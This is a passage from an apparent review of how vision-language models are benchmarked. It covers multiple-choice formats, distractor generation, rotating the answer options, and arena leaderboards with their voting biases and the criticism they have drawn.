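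The format gap can be negative. In *You May Speak Freely*, Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested three models on seven datasets of birds, flowers, cars, aircraft and food, with 100 to 1,486 classes each. In one condition, software restricted the model's output to names on the dataset's list. In the other, the model replied freely, then picked the listed name that best fitted its reply without seeing the image again. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 39.5% when restricted to the list and 56.4% when it replied freely, a gap of −17 points. About 7 of those points came from removing the instruction to answer with the name only, which had kept the model from describing what it saw.

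## Making multiple-choice questions harder to exploit

Free-form replies are hard to mark consistently. Changing the judge, the pass mark or the text encoder can move their scores by ten points or more, even when the replies stay the same. Checking a letter against an answer key takes little effort, and anyone who repeats the test later can compare the new score with the old one. This is the best argument for keeping answer options, and several research groups have tried to repair multiple-choice questions instead of abandoning them.

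### Problems with marking open answers

In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how inaccurate the marking of open answers can be. They gave 12 models open questions from VQAv2, asked for short answers, and used the dataset's official marking rules. GPT-4o scored 32% under these rules and 88% after people corrected the marks. The rules gave no credit for "On his chin" when the reference answer was "chin", or for "Two sinks" when it was "2". The paper also attributes about 66% of GPT-4o's errors to faulty marking, but correcting those would raise its score only to about 77%, so the two figures are not quite consistent.

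The rules also ranked the 12 models poorly. Zhang, Su and colleagues built a GPT-4o judge that agreed closely with people on VQAv2 (0.95), and its ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the rules' ranking.

Scores from model judges can change when developers update the judges. On MM-Vet, a test where answers average 63 words, two versions of GPT-4o marked the same replies. The newer version's scores were 6% higher because it tended to give 1.0 to nearly correct replies that the older one gave 0.9. Comparing a new model's score with one published before the update would therefore overstate any improvement. Once the developer withdraws the old version, nobody can repeat the original marking.

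Both versions ranked the 12 models in the same order, though, so the update affects comparisons of scores between papers but not rankings within one. It would also matter less with a yes-or-no verdict, which would probably be the same for 0.9 and 1.0, or with a downloadable judge that stays the same until the tester replaces it. Disagreement between companies' judges is harder to fix. On one of the video benchmarks, the two judges that Piercy and colleagues used ranked different systems first.

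### Turning open questions into multiple-choice ones

The solution that Zhang, Su and colleagues propose is AutoConverter, a program that keeps an open question and its reference answer and adds three distractors. GPT-4o does all the work, in five roles:

1. Proposers suggest wrong answers based on five kinds of mistake: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data and being misled by the question.
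2. A reviewer comments on how plausible and difficult each suggestion is. The proposers revise their suggestions and drop any that are too close to the right answer.
3. A selector picks the three hardest.
4. An evaluator rates from 1 to 5 how certain it is that the question has exactly one right answer.
5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner changes the distractors and the evaluator rates the question again, for up to three rounds.

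One question shows a triangle inside a circle and asks for the circle's radius. The triangle's longest side is the circle's diameter, and its other two sides are 8 and 15 inches. The diameter is 17 inches, so the radius is 8.5. AutoConverter's wrong options are 17 (confusing radius with diameter), 23 (adding the two short sides) and 9.5 (halving 17 incorrectly). Each results from a mistake a model might make, so a model that makes one of these mistakes will find its wrong answer among the options.

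To test the program, the researchers replaced the human-written distractors in MMMU and compared four small models' scores. The second column shows scores with distractors that GPT-4o wrote from a single simple prompt.

| | Human distractors | Simple request | AutoConverter | AutoConverter without the refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 33.4% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.2% | 40.6% | 37.2% | 34.2% |
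| Phi-3.5-Vision | 46.0% | 50.2% | 44.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.4% | 59.0% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| Average | 41.8% | 46.0% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Evaluator's rating (out of 5) | 4.59 | 4.59 | 4.69 | 4.28 |

AutoConverter's distractors were about as hard as the human-written ones, with two models scoring lower and two slightly higher. The last column shows why distractors shouldn't be judged by difficulty alone. Without the refiner, the questions were even harder, but the evaluator's rating fell, so some of the extra difficulty probably came from distractors that were also correct.

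The researchers then used AutoConverter to build VMCBench, which has 9,018 questions from 20 datasets. Annotators checked every question the evaluator rated below 5 and a sample of those rated 5. They judged 95% of the sampled questions rated 5 to be sound, compared with 84% of those rated 4 and about half of those rated 1 or 2. About 7,000 questions rated 5 went into the benchmark unchecked, so about 350 of them are probably faulty. Wrong answers in the original datasets caused 59% of the faults the annotators found.

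As in MMLU-Pro, the style of the options may also provide clues, because the correct answer comes from the original dataset and GPT-4o writes the other three.

### Do the new questions rank models correctly?

Zhang, Su and colleagues tested whether conversion preserves the order of models. They used a model judge's ranking on the open questions as the standard and compared it with two others, one from the converted multiple-choice questions and one from rule-based marking of the open replies.

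| Rank correlation with the judge's ranking | VQAv2 | OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted multiple-choice questions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Open replies marked by rules | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

For testers who can't use a model judge, this is strong evidence that well-made options are better than exact matching. But the test assumes that the judge ranks models correctly. If it does, a tester who only wants a ranking could use the judge directly and keep the questions open. Converting them to multiple choice adds a score that doesn't depend on the judge's version.

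A correlation of 0.71 also allows large ranking errors. If the OKVQA test used 12 models, as the VQAv2 test did, a typical model was two or three places from its position in the judge's ranking.

All three datasets ask short factual questions, such as how many sinks a room has. The judge only checks whether the reply contains the right fact, and picking the right option requires much the same knowledge. In a conversation, users also care about which details the model includes, how it explains them and whether it admits uncertainty. Two models that know the same facts can differ widely in these ways, and neither the converted questions nor the judge's marks on the open ones would show these differences.

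### Rotating the options

Even with better distractors, a model can guess or favor a particular letter. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced circular evaluation to address both problems. The model answers a four-option question four times, once for each rotation of the options, and must be right every time to get credit. In the paper's example, a model counts the apples in a picture correctly on three passes but gets one wrong, so it receives no credit. The tester can stop at the first wrong answer, so the full test takes fewer than four times as many passes as an ordinary one.

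A model that guesses at random gets all four passes right with a probability of 0.25⁴ = 0.0039, or about 0.4%, compared with 25% for a single pass. If a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses afresh on every pass for the rest, its expected score with K options is

score = p + (1 − p)/Kᴷ.

With p = 0.40 and four options, this comes to 40.2%, compared with 55% in an ordinary test.

Circular evaluation can also correct a ranking. In the earlier example, model B beat model A by 72.5% to 62.5% because it could narrow the questions it didn't know to two options. Under circular evaluation, B answers only 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of those questions correctly in all four passes. A then leads by 50.2% to 48.4%, close to the 50% and 45% they would score without options.

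Rotating the options works only if B's guesses change from pass to pass. If B always picks the same option because of how that option is worded, its score stays at 72.5%. In the cube-counting test, rotation would catch a model that always picks the third option, but one that always picks the middle number would still get full marks.

Circular evaluation changed the ranking at the top of MMBench. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max both scored 85.1% on a single pass, ahead of InternLM-XComposer2 with 83.8%. With the answer choices rotated, InternLM-XComposer2 led with 79.1%, followed by Qwen-VL-Max with 76.4% and GPT-4V with 74.3%. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so almost none of its correct answers stayed correct when the choices were reordered. The gap between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 grew from 2.1 points to 4.7.

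Circular evaluation also penalises occasional slips. If every question had four options, removing lucky guesses would have lowered GPT-4V's score by about 5 points, but it fell by 10.8. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each pass gets all four passes right only 81% of the time, although a user who asks once would get a correct answer 95% of the time. Adding options makes the method stricter. *MangaUB* (2024) tests understanding of Japanese comics with up to seven options per question, so it also reports how often a model's most frequent answer across the rotations is right. *DatBench* uses circular evaluation where removing the options isn't feasible.

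Rotating the options barely affects a score averaged over questions. When Zhang, Su and colleagues shuffled VMCBench's options twice, no model's score moved by more than half a point from the original. A model's average can stay the same even if its answers to individual questions change, because the gains and losses cancel out, but circular evaluation detects those changes.

### Letters, brackets and line breaks

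Some models in the MMBench test described their chosen option without giving its letter. Simple rules could identify the chosen option in only 65% of VisualGLM-6B's replies, and using GPT-4 to interpret the rest raised VisualGLM-6B's accuracy from 39.9% to 63.1%. On a sample of replies that the rules couldn't match to an option, GPT-4 chose the same option as human readers 91.5% of the time.

In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues didn't use this help and accepted only an exact label. They tested seven models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on five datasets, writing the options in 48 formats. These combined four kinds of label (capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals), four kinds of punctuation (a dot, a colon, a closing bracket or a pair of brackets) and three separators between options (a line break,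 comma or semicolon). They asked each question with the options in every rotation but scored each rotation separately, so one wrong answer didn't make the whole question count as wrong.

The table shows results for five of the models on A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge through questions about photographs. All three formats put each option on a new line. The "(a)" format is the dataset's usual one.

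| | Labels like "A." | Labels like "(a)" | Valid replies with "(a)" | Labels like "I." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 91.1% | 42.4% | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.6% | 44.3% | 54.0% | 85.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.1% | 12.3% | 13.9% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.6% | 78.1% | 100% | 77.8% |

LLaVA-OneVision falls from first place to second-last of the seven models when the option labels change from "A." to "(a)". But fewer than half of its replies in the "(a)" format were valid labels, and 89% of those were right. The drop therefore comes almost entirely from replies that the exact-match marking couldn't accept. The researchers had limited replies to the length of a label, so a reply that began with a bracket may have had no room for the letter. Their conclusion that failures to follow instructions play only a minor role doesn't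 hold for this example, which they use to introduce the problem.

With Roman numerals as labels, LLaVA-OneVision lost 31 points even though over 99% of its replies were valid, so it must have been picking the wrong labels.

The variation across formats comes partly from the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens before a model processes it. With labels like "(A)", the tokenizer may join the opening bracket and the letter into one token, so the separate token "A" that the model has to produce never appears in the prompt. Gemma-3's tokenizer always keeps the letter separate, and Gemma-3 varied least across the formats. Tokenization can't be the only cause, though, because joined tokens hurt LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL but not Qwen2.5-VL, which uses the same type of tokenizer.

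Ordinary formats gave much steadier results. With capital letters and line breaks, all seven models ranked in the same order on A-OKVQA whether a dot, a colon or a closing bracket followed the letter. MMMU's "(A)" format is riskier, since it lowered Qwen2-VL's A-OKVQA score by nearly 8 points. Giving each model the format that worked best for it on a different dataset raised the average A-OKVQA score by about 22 points, but changed the averages on the other datasets by less than one point. Most of the problem therefore seems to come from a few bad formats that testers can avoid.

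Larger models' scores also vary with the format. On V*Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 formats.

The researchers also removed the options from the questions in three datasets and had Qwen2.5-32B judge the replies. They measured agreement between model rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.09 on A-OKVQA, 0.52 on HRBench-4K (a test with high-resolution images) and 0.67 on V*Bench. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from the published average scores, was 0.04, 0.71 and 0.86, respectively.

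On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL came first with options and last without them, falling from 86.8% to 30.3%. Using only the "A." scores still gives a Spearman correlation of just 0.11, so bad formats don't explain the disagreement between the two rankings. The open questions may explain some of it, because the researchers turned the correct options into reference sentences, and many questions may have several good answers once the options are gone. Five of the seven models also scored between 30% and 35% without options, so their order is uncertain. Agreement was best on V*Bench, which already had reference answers for open questions.

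### Answering without the question

A distractor can also be too easy to rule out because it has nothing to do with the picture. Suppose a photograph shows a child flying a kite, and the options are a kite, a piano, a canoe and a microscope. A model can pick the kite without knowing the question. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Zhang, Li and Fernando, 2025) calls this easy-options bias. The random class names in the ImageNet test had a similar weakness.

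Five small models received the image or video and the options, but not the question. Across six benchmarks, they averaged 51.6%, compared with 61.1% when they also had the question. If chance is about 25%, nearly three quarters of the score above chance remains without the question. Even simple image-text matching with CLIP picked the right option 42.1% of the time.

The paper's claim that the bias affects over 80% of questions is much less informative, because a question counts if any one of the five models answers it correctly. With four options, at least one of five random guessers would be right on 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of questions, only slightly below the 78.6% found on MMStar. All five models answered correctly without seeing the question on 13.7% of MMStar and 27.2% of NExT-QA, which is better evidence of bias, although shared habits could produce some of this agreement.

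GroundAttack makes multiple-choice questions harder to exploit by replacing the wrong answers with ones that fit the image or video. One model describes the image or video, and a second uses the description, question and correct answer to write 128 wrong answers. GroundAttack sorts these into four groups by meaning and keeps the answer from each group that a CLIP-like model rates closest to the image or video. Generating the wrong answers for both NExT-QA and MMStar cost $8.75.

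| | Original options | New options | Original, no question | New, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.6% | 50.4% | 62.3% | 25.6% |
| NExT-QA, ViLA-3B | 61.9% | 37.9% | 50.4% | 28.6% |
| NExT-QA, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 59.6% | 25.8% | 52.1% | 18.4% |
| MMStar, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.5% | 51.8% | 40.0% | 33.1% |
| MMStar, ViLA-3B | 40.5% | 29.9% | 39.6% | 25.4% |
| MMStar, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 49.3% | 30.6% | 42.5% | 21.7% |

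When models weren't shown the question, their NExT-QA scores fell close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Some models stayed further above chance on MMStar, where part of the drop comes from having five options instead of four.

When given the question, the five models kept the same order on both datasets, but some gaps between them changed a lot. On NExT-QA, ViLA-3B's lead over DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny grew from only 2 points with the original options to 12 with the revised ones.

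However, some of the new distractors may be correct answers. GroundAttack selects the ones that match the picture best, and Zhang, Li and Fernando did no human study of their quality. AutoConverter's results without its refiner show that faulty distractors can lower scores, just as difficult ones do. Until people check the new NExT-QA options, it is unclear how much of Qwen2.5-VL's 29-point drop comes from better questions.

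## Votes from real conversations about images

Better distractors make a multiple-choice test harder to exploit, but they don't make its questions more like the ones people ask. In an arena, users supply the questions and judge the replies. A user uploads an image and types a request, and two anonymous models reply side by side. The user can continue the conversation or vote for the left reply, the right reply, a tie or "both bad". After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. Because there is no reference answer, replies don't lose marks for unexpected wording, but nobody checks whether the winning reply is true.

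In 2024, academic researchers opened WildVision, an arena for images, and a group at Berkeley added images to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing text models. Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

### From votes to scores

A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arenas use the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives each model a score s and assumes that

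P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)).

A program searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. Only differences between scores matter. The 400 is an arbitrary choice that sets the scale, so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

On the first image leaderboard that LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, published that June, GPT-4o had 1226 points and Claude 3 Haiku had 1000. The expected share of votes for GPT-4o against Haiku is therefore

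1 / (1 + 10^(−226/400)) = 0.79.

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was second with 1209, the win probability is only 0.52. *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), which announced the leaderboard, gives the formula with e in place of 10. Using e would lower 0.79 to 0.64, but it is probably a slip, since WildVision uses 10 and reports following Chatbot Arena's method.

Careless votes affect these scores much as lucky guesses affect a multiple-choice test. If a fifth of voters clicked at random, GPT-4o would beat Haiku in 73% of votes instead of 79%, and its lead would shrink from 226 points to about 172. The models would stay in the same order as long as the carelessness affected every pair equally. But if voters tended to favour one kind of reply, such as the longer one, the order could change.

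### WildVision and the college exam

*WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reported 8,076 votes collected over 102 days. Users declared a tie or called both replies bad in 29% of them. To check the quality of the votes, two experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and agreed with the users 72.5% of the time on average.

The paper lists arena scores for 22 models and MMMU scores for 19 of them, so readers can directly compare votes with results on a mostly multiple-choice exam. The table shows eight of these models and their ranks among the 19.

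| Model | MMMU | Place on MMMU | Arena score | Place in the arena | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 1 | 1235 | 1 | 434 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4% | 2 | 1100 | 4 | 908 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 47.9% | 8 | 1061 | 5 | 2,229 |
| CogVLM | 32.1% | 18 | 1016 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.2% | 7 | 1002 | 9 | 419 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-7B | 35.1% | 15 | 992 | 10 | 1,367 |
| Bunny | 38.2% | 9 | 921 | 15 | 389 |
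| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.4% | 12 | 891 | 17 | 299 |

Over all 19 models, the squared differences in rank add up to 213, which gives ρ = 1 − 1,278/6,840 = 0.81. CogVLM accounts for 100 of the 213. It scored 18 points below Claude 3 Haiku on the exam but finished just above it in the arena. Without CogVLM, the correlation is 0.90.

The evidence that users like CogVLM more than its exam scores would suggest is thin. Its 14-point lead over Haiku amounts to winning 52% of votes, which is well within chance given Haiku's 419 battles. CogVLM also trails Haiku in five of the six categories that Lu and colleagues score separately (three types of question and three types of image). Long replies can't explain its overall lead, since CogVLM's averaged 63 tokens and Haiku's 97 on a set of 500 requests taken from the arena.

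Several other places on the leaderboard are just as uncertain. Idefics2 had only 100 battles. With 100 votes, a measured win rate of 50% has a 95% range of roughly 40% to 60%, equivalent to 70 arena points either way, so Idefics2 could belong anywhere from 10th to 18th of the 22. The formula also fits some pairs poorly. Based on the scores, GPT-4o should beat GPT-4V in 64% of battles, but Lu and colleagues report that it won 77%. This gap may also be due to chance, or to how they counted ties.

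As with the rewritten MMMU questions, much of the overall correlation comes from the wide range of models. The correlation is 0.76 among the eight models with the best MMMU scores, but 0.22 among the eleven that scored below 40%, or 0.51 if CogVLM is excluded from the eleven. These eleven scored between 30.6% and 38.2%, not far above chance, so their exam scores barely distinguish them. Users could still tell them apart, because a model that fails college physics may describe a holiday photograph well.

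Five models on LMSYS's first leaderboard also have MMMU scores in the WildVision paper. Their MMMU scores give the same order as Chatbot Arena's votes, while WildVision's votes swap Claude 3 Sonnet and LLaVA-NEXT-34B. Five models of very different strength are weak evidence, but in this coarse comparison MMMU predicted Chatbot Arena's ranking at least as well as WildVision's votes did.

Of the existing benchmarks that Lu and colleagues compared with their arena, the free-form test MM-Vet agreed best with the votes, followed by MMMU and MMStar. One would expect this order if format matters, though the tests also differ in subject.

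### What people ask

Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released *VisionArena*, a much larger collection of 230,000 conversations held on Chatbot Arena from February to September 2024. In 200,000 of them, users talked to one model directly. The other 30,000 were battles among 17 models, with user votes.

People asked models to help with mathematics and code, identify paintings and places, analyse tables and diagrams, explain jokes, and write stories. Most requests required reading text in the image. The requests overlap somewhat with exams, because many users uploaded photos of homework, which can include multiple-choice questions.

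Direct chats had more homework, coding and diagrams than battles, which had more captions, humour and creative writing. Chou and colleagues suspect that people used direct chat to get free access to commercial models for daily tasks. If so, the votes came disproportionately from people who were playing with the models or testing them, and the scores give too little weight to practical work.

This matters because a model's place depends on the request. The table shows places among the 17 models.

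| Model | All battles | Several turns | Captions | Coding | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 9 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Reka Flash | 11 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 11 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 14 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| CogVLM2 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 16 |

Reka Flash ranks four places above Haiku for writing captions but four places below it for interpreting diagrams. GPT-4o leads on coding and diagrams, where misreading the image makes the answer wrong, and the experimental Gemini leads on captions, humour and creative writing.

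In conversations with several turns, all three Claude 3 models moved up the ranking (Opus from 8th to 7th, Sonnet from 10th to 8th and Haiku from 12th to 11th), while Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 7th to 9th. The average battle had only 1.3 turns, so the overall scores mostly reflect first replies. The quality of the first reply may also affect whether users continue, which would make multi-turn battles hard to compare with the rest.

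Language changes the order even more. InternVL2-26B was 8th in English, 4th in Chinese and 14th in Russian.

### How length sways votes

A letter answer has no style, but a free-form reply can be long or short, plain or full of bold type and bullet points. To measure how much this affects votes, Chou and colleagues added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

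β is a model's strength, z lists the differences in style between the two replies (length, headings, lists and bold type), and γ holds the weight of each difference. The program estimates β and γ together from the votes. If long replies tend to win whichever model wrote them, the program counts that advantage in γ instead of β.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.27 over all battles. If two models are equally strong, a reply that is longer by one unit of the paper's normalised length difference wins 57% of the time. Lists and headings had almost no effect once length was accounted for, and bold type had a weight of only 0.05.

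| Request | Weight of length | Longer reply wins | Votes for "both bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.46 | 61% | 11% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 59% | 14% |
| Humour | 0.30 | 57% | 18% |
| Reading text | 0.25 | 56% | 21% |
| Coding | 0.20 | 55% | 29% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 55% | 31% |

Across these six types, length affects votes less as "both bad" becomes more common. Chou and colleagues plausibly suggest that most models can identify the main subject of a photograph, so both captions are usually acceptable and the user decides by style. When a model fails a homework problem, extra length doesn't make up for it.

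A second version of the adjusted model included a count of the named people, places and things in each reply. This count had a weight of 0.13 overall and 0.25 when users asked what or who was in the picture. Voters seem to reward specific names, so "golden retriever" would presumably beat "a dog" on such questions. The strict marking of ImageNet replies also required specific names.

After the adjustment for length and formatting, InternVL2-26B, Reka Flash and LLaVA-1.6-34B fell in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and the small model MiniCPM rose. This fits the lengths of their replies. On a separate set of 500 requests, InternVL2-26B averaged 515 tokens per reply and Haiku 155. Chou and colleagues write that some developers may be "preference hacking", which means training models to win votes with long or nicely formatted replies.

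However, a longer caption often describes more of the picture, and a user may prefer it for that reason. The adjusted ranking doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so it removes some of the credit for both. InternVL2's original rank may be the better guide for someone who wants full descriptions.

### Training on arena conversations

Chou and colleagues also trained Meta's downloadable model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 100,000 arena conversations with 16 strong models, leaving its image encoder unchanged. They trained a second copy on the same number of examples from LLaVA-Instruct, an older training set. They compared both with Meta's own version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions using over 3 million examples.

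The measure of preference was WildVision-Bench, a set of 500 requests from the WildVision arena. For each request, GPT-4o judges whether a model's reply is better than Claude 3 Sonnet's.

| Training | WildVision-Bench | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 47.2 | 50.7% | 28% | 48.6% |
| Arena conversations | 56.9 | 43.0% | 27% | 45.2% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 10.4 | 27.9% | 12% | 38.7% |

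The model trained on arena conversations scored 9.7 points higher than Meta's version on preference but 7.7 points lower on MMMU. A developer who looked only at MMMU would have rejected the model whose replies the judge preferred. Preference and exam scores can move in opposite directions, as multiple-choice and open scores did when Liu and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions.

The size of the MMMU loss is uncertain, because Meta reported the 50.7% itself, possibly under different test conditions, and the two models were only a point apart on the harder MMMU-Pro. The arena-trained model did slightly better than Meta's on MME, which uses yes-or-no questions. Training on the arena conversations instead of LLaVA-Instruct improved every score in the table, including MMMU by 15 points (the abstract says 17). Good training data can evidently raise both kinds of score, and they conflicted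 only in the comparison with Meta's model, which had already had much more training.

The preference gain also needs some caution because GPT-4o was the judge, and several versions of it were among the 16 models whose replies served as training data. The trained model may have learned to write like the judge. There are no human votes on the new model to settle this.

### What a vote can't measure

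One user uploaded a transit map and asked which line connects the stations Trolskaholm and Solköping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the Bullet line and GPT-4o the Midnight line. The experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro named the Sunrise line and said the user could follow it all the way down. All three were wrong. A user who checked the map could vote "both bad", but one who asked because they couldn't read the map would have had to choose between two confident wrong answers. Chou and colleagues stress that their benchmark measures preference and doesn't explicitly evaluate factual accuracy.

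Experts and the public vote fairly similarly. Four PhD students labelled 516 responses, and the ranking from their labels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the public ranking. On 100 battles that three of them judged, users and experts agreed 72% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 77% among the experts. This suggests that most users vote with some care. But the students, like the public, chose the reply they preferred, so the comparison can't show how often voters rewarded a false reply.

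Chou and colleagues infer from the languages and topics that most voters live in North America, Europe and East Asia and work in technical fields. Medical images, maps, satellite pictures and help for blind people are rare in the data, so a hospital or a charity for the blind would learn little from the overall score.

Two arenas can give noticeably different results when used to judge the same benchmark. Lu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between WildVision-Bench and their own arena. Chou and colleagues compared WildVision-Bench with Chatbot Arena's image leaderboard of October 2024, using 16 models, and found a correlation of 0.80. Their own set of 500 requests, VisionArena-Bench, had a correlation of 0.97 with that leaderboard on the same models.

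Each benchmark agreed best with the arena that supplied its requests. VisionArena-Bench compares replies with GPT-4 Turbo's instead of Claude 3 Sonnet's, but switching to Claude 3 Sonnet left the correlation unchanged. Its advantage is therefore more likely to come from the choice of requests and differences in the judge's instructions. A correlation of 0.80 with another site's votes is about the same as MMMU's 0.81 with WildVision's votes, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the model sets differ. Taking requests from real users clearly doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will agree with other real users.

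### The image leaderboard in 2026

By March 13, 2026, Arena (2026) had 694,202 votes on its image leaderboard, covering 102 models. Google's models ranked first, second and fourth with 1288, 1279 and 1274 points, and an OpenAI model ranked third with 1278. CodeSOTA's *AI Vision Arena*, which copies the leaderboard with slightly different scores, lists the three Google models as Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

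The margins at the top were small. According to Arena's error estimates, any of the top four could be the true leader. Gemini 3 Pro led the tenth model by 43 points, so it would win 56% of votes between them. It would win 91% against the last of the 102 models.

That leaderboard is now out of date. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol on July 31, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on September 13, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on October 9. The March scores therefore can't be compared model by model with the latest MMMU-Pro results, because Claude Fable 5.1, which leads Vals AI's MMMU-Pro ranking, was added six months later.

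Arena's overall leaderboard is more recent but isn't limited to images. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, gives the scores for November 16 to 22. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Claude Fable 5.1 was ninth with 1503. In a direct vote, the leader would beat Fable 5.1 about 53% of the time. Fable 5.1 ranked first on MMMU-Pro, but its ninth place here is weak evidence of a conflict between the two results, because the 24-point gap is small and the tasks are mostly of a different kind.

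Neither kind of test now separates the best models well. MMMU-Pro is saturated, while Arena scores have no upper limit but bunch together when voters see little difference between replies or are evenly split on which they prefer. Harder questions could spread out the MMMU-Pro scores again, but Arena can't make its users ask harder questions.

An arena score is also less stable than an exam result. Claude 3 Opus scored 1084 on LMSYS's first image leaderboard and 1059 on LMArena's in October 2025, though the model had not changed. Scores can shift because they are relative to other models, and because the voters, their requests and the calculation change over time.

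### Criticism of arenas and the operators' changes

Singh, Nan and colleagues published the best-known criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in April 2025. They objected that a few large companies could anonymously test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. The operators replied that any developer may test before release, and that the leaderboard lists only released versions.

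The reply doesn't fully resolve the statistical problem, because a company can release whichever version scored highest. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, each with a 95% margin of error of 10 points. The top scorer's result will be about 8 points too high on average, through luck alone. On the March image leaderboard, 8 extra points would have lifted the ninth model to sixth.

Arena has a partial remedy. Since September 2025, it has labelled a score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release, and the label stays until enough new votes arrive. Any luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to the new ones, so the excess should shrink. In July 2026, Arena went further and recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards, including the image one, using only votes from July 1 onwards.

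Private testing also gives companies an advantage that new votes can't remove, because a company that takes part in many battles sees many real requests and can train on them. The Llama experiment shows that training on arena conversations can raise a preference score substantially without raising an exam score much.

Critics have also questioned the votes themselves. Arena has responded with a series of filters:

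- It limits repeated copies of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes.
- It discards conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name, less than 4% of the total.
- It removes users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.
- On the image leaderboard, it drops requests to generate a picture, which the models there had no means of fulfilling.

These filters deal with careless and dishonest votes. They don't touch the problem of an honest voter who prefers a well-written mistake.

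In May 2026, Arena made a change that addresses the difference Chou and colleagues had found between battles and ordinary use. It began counting votes from the 10% of direct chats that it had been converting into battles since March. The requests in these chats are longer and harder than those in ordinary battles and include more coding, so the scores should now better reflect practical work.

In the new votes, users favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model, as Chou and colleagues had done for length. WildVision's votes were split almost evenly, with 2,932 for the left reply and 2,839 for the right, so the left-side bias may come from interrupting a direct chat.

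The operator, Arena, now also has a commercial interest. It reports an annual revenue rate of $100 million, over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, and its changelog mentions customers as well as its community. Outsiders could check the 2024 results because Chou and colleagues released the conversations and votes behind them. Releasing similar data would be the most direct way for Arena to show that its current scores don't favour anyone.

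## Long descriptions marked against a checklist

Arena voters may reward a well-written description that is wrong. Checking each statement would catch more of these mistakes, but a long description is hard to check because the model chooses what to put in it. A multiple-choice question already includes the things that matter, whereas a model describing a photograph of a kitchen must decide whether to mention the kettle, the tiles or the calendar on the wall. It can leave out something important or hallucinate, which is researchers' term for adding things that aren't there.

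### Invented objects

POPE, a widely used test of hallucinated objects, has models answer yes-or-no questions rather than write descriptions. The questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", cover both objects that are in the picture and objects that aren't, as *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) explains. The researchers chose this format because existing checks of free captions were sensitive to the wording of the request and favoured short captions.

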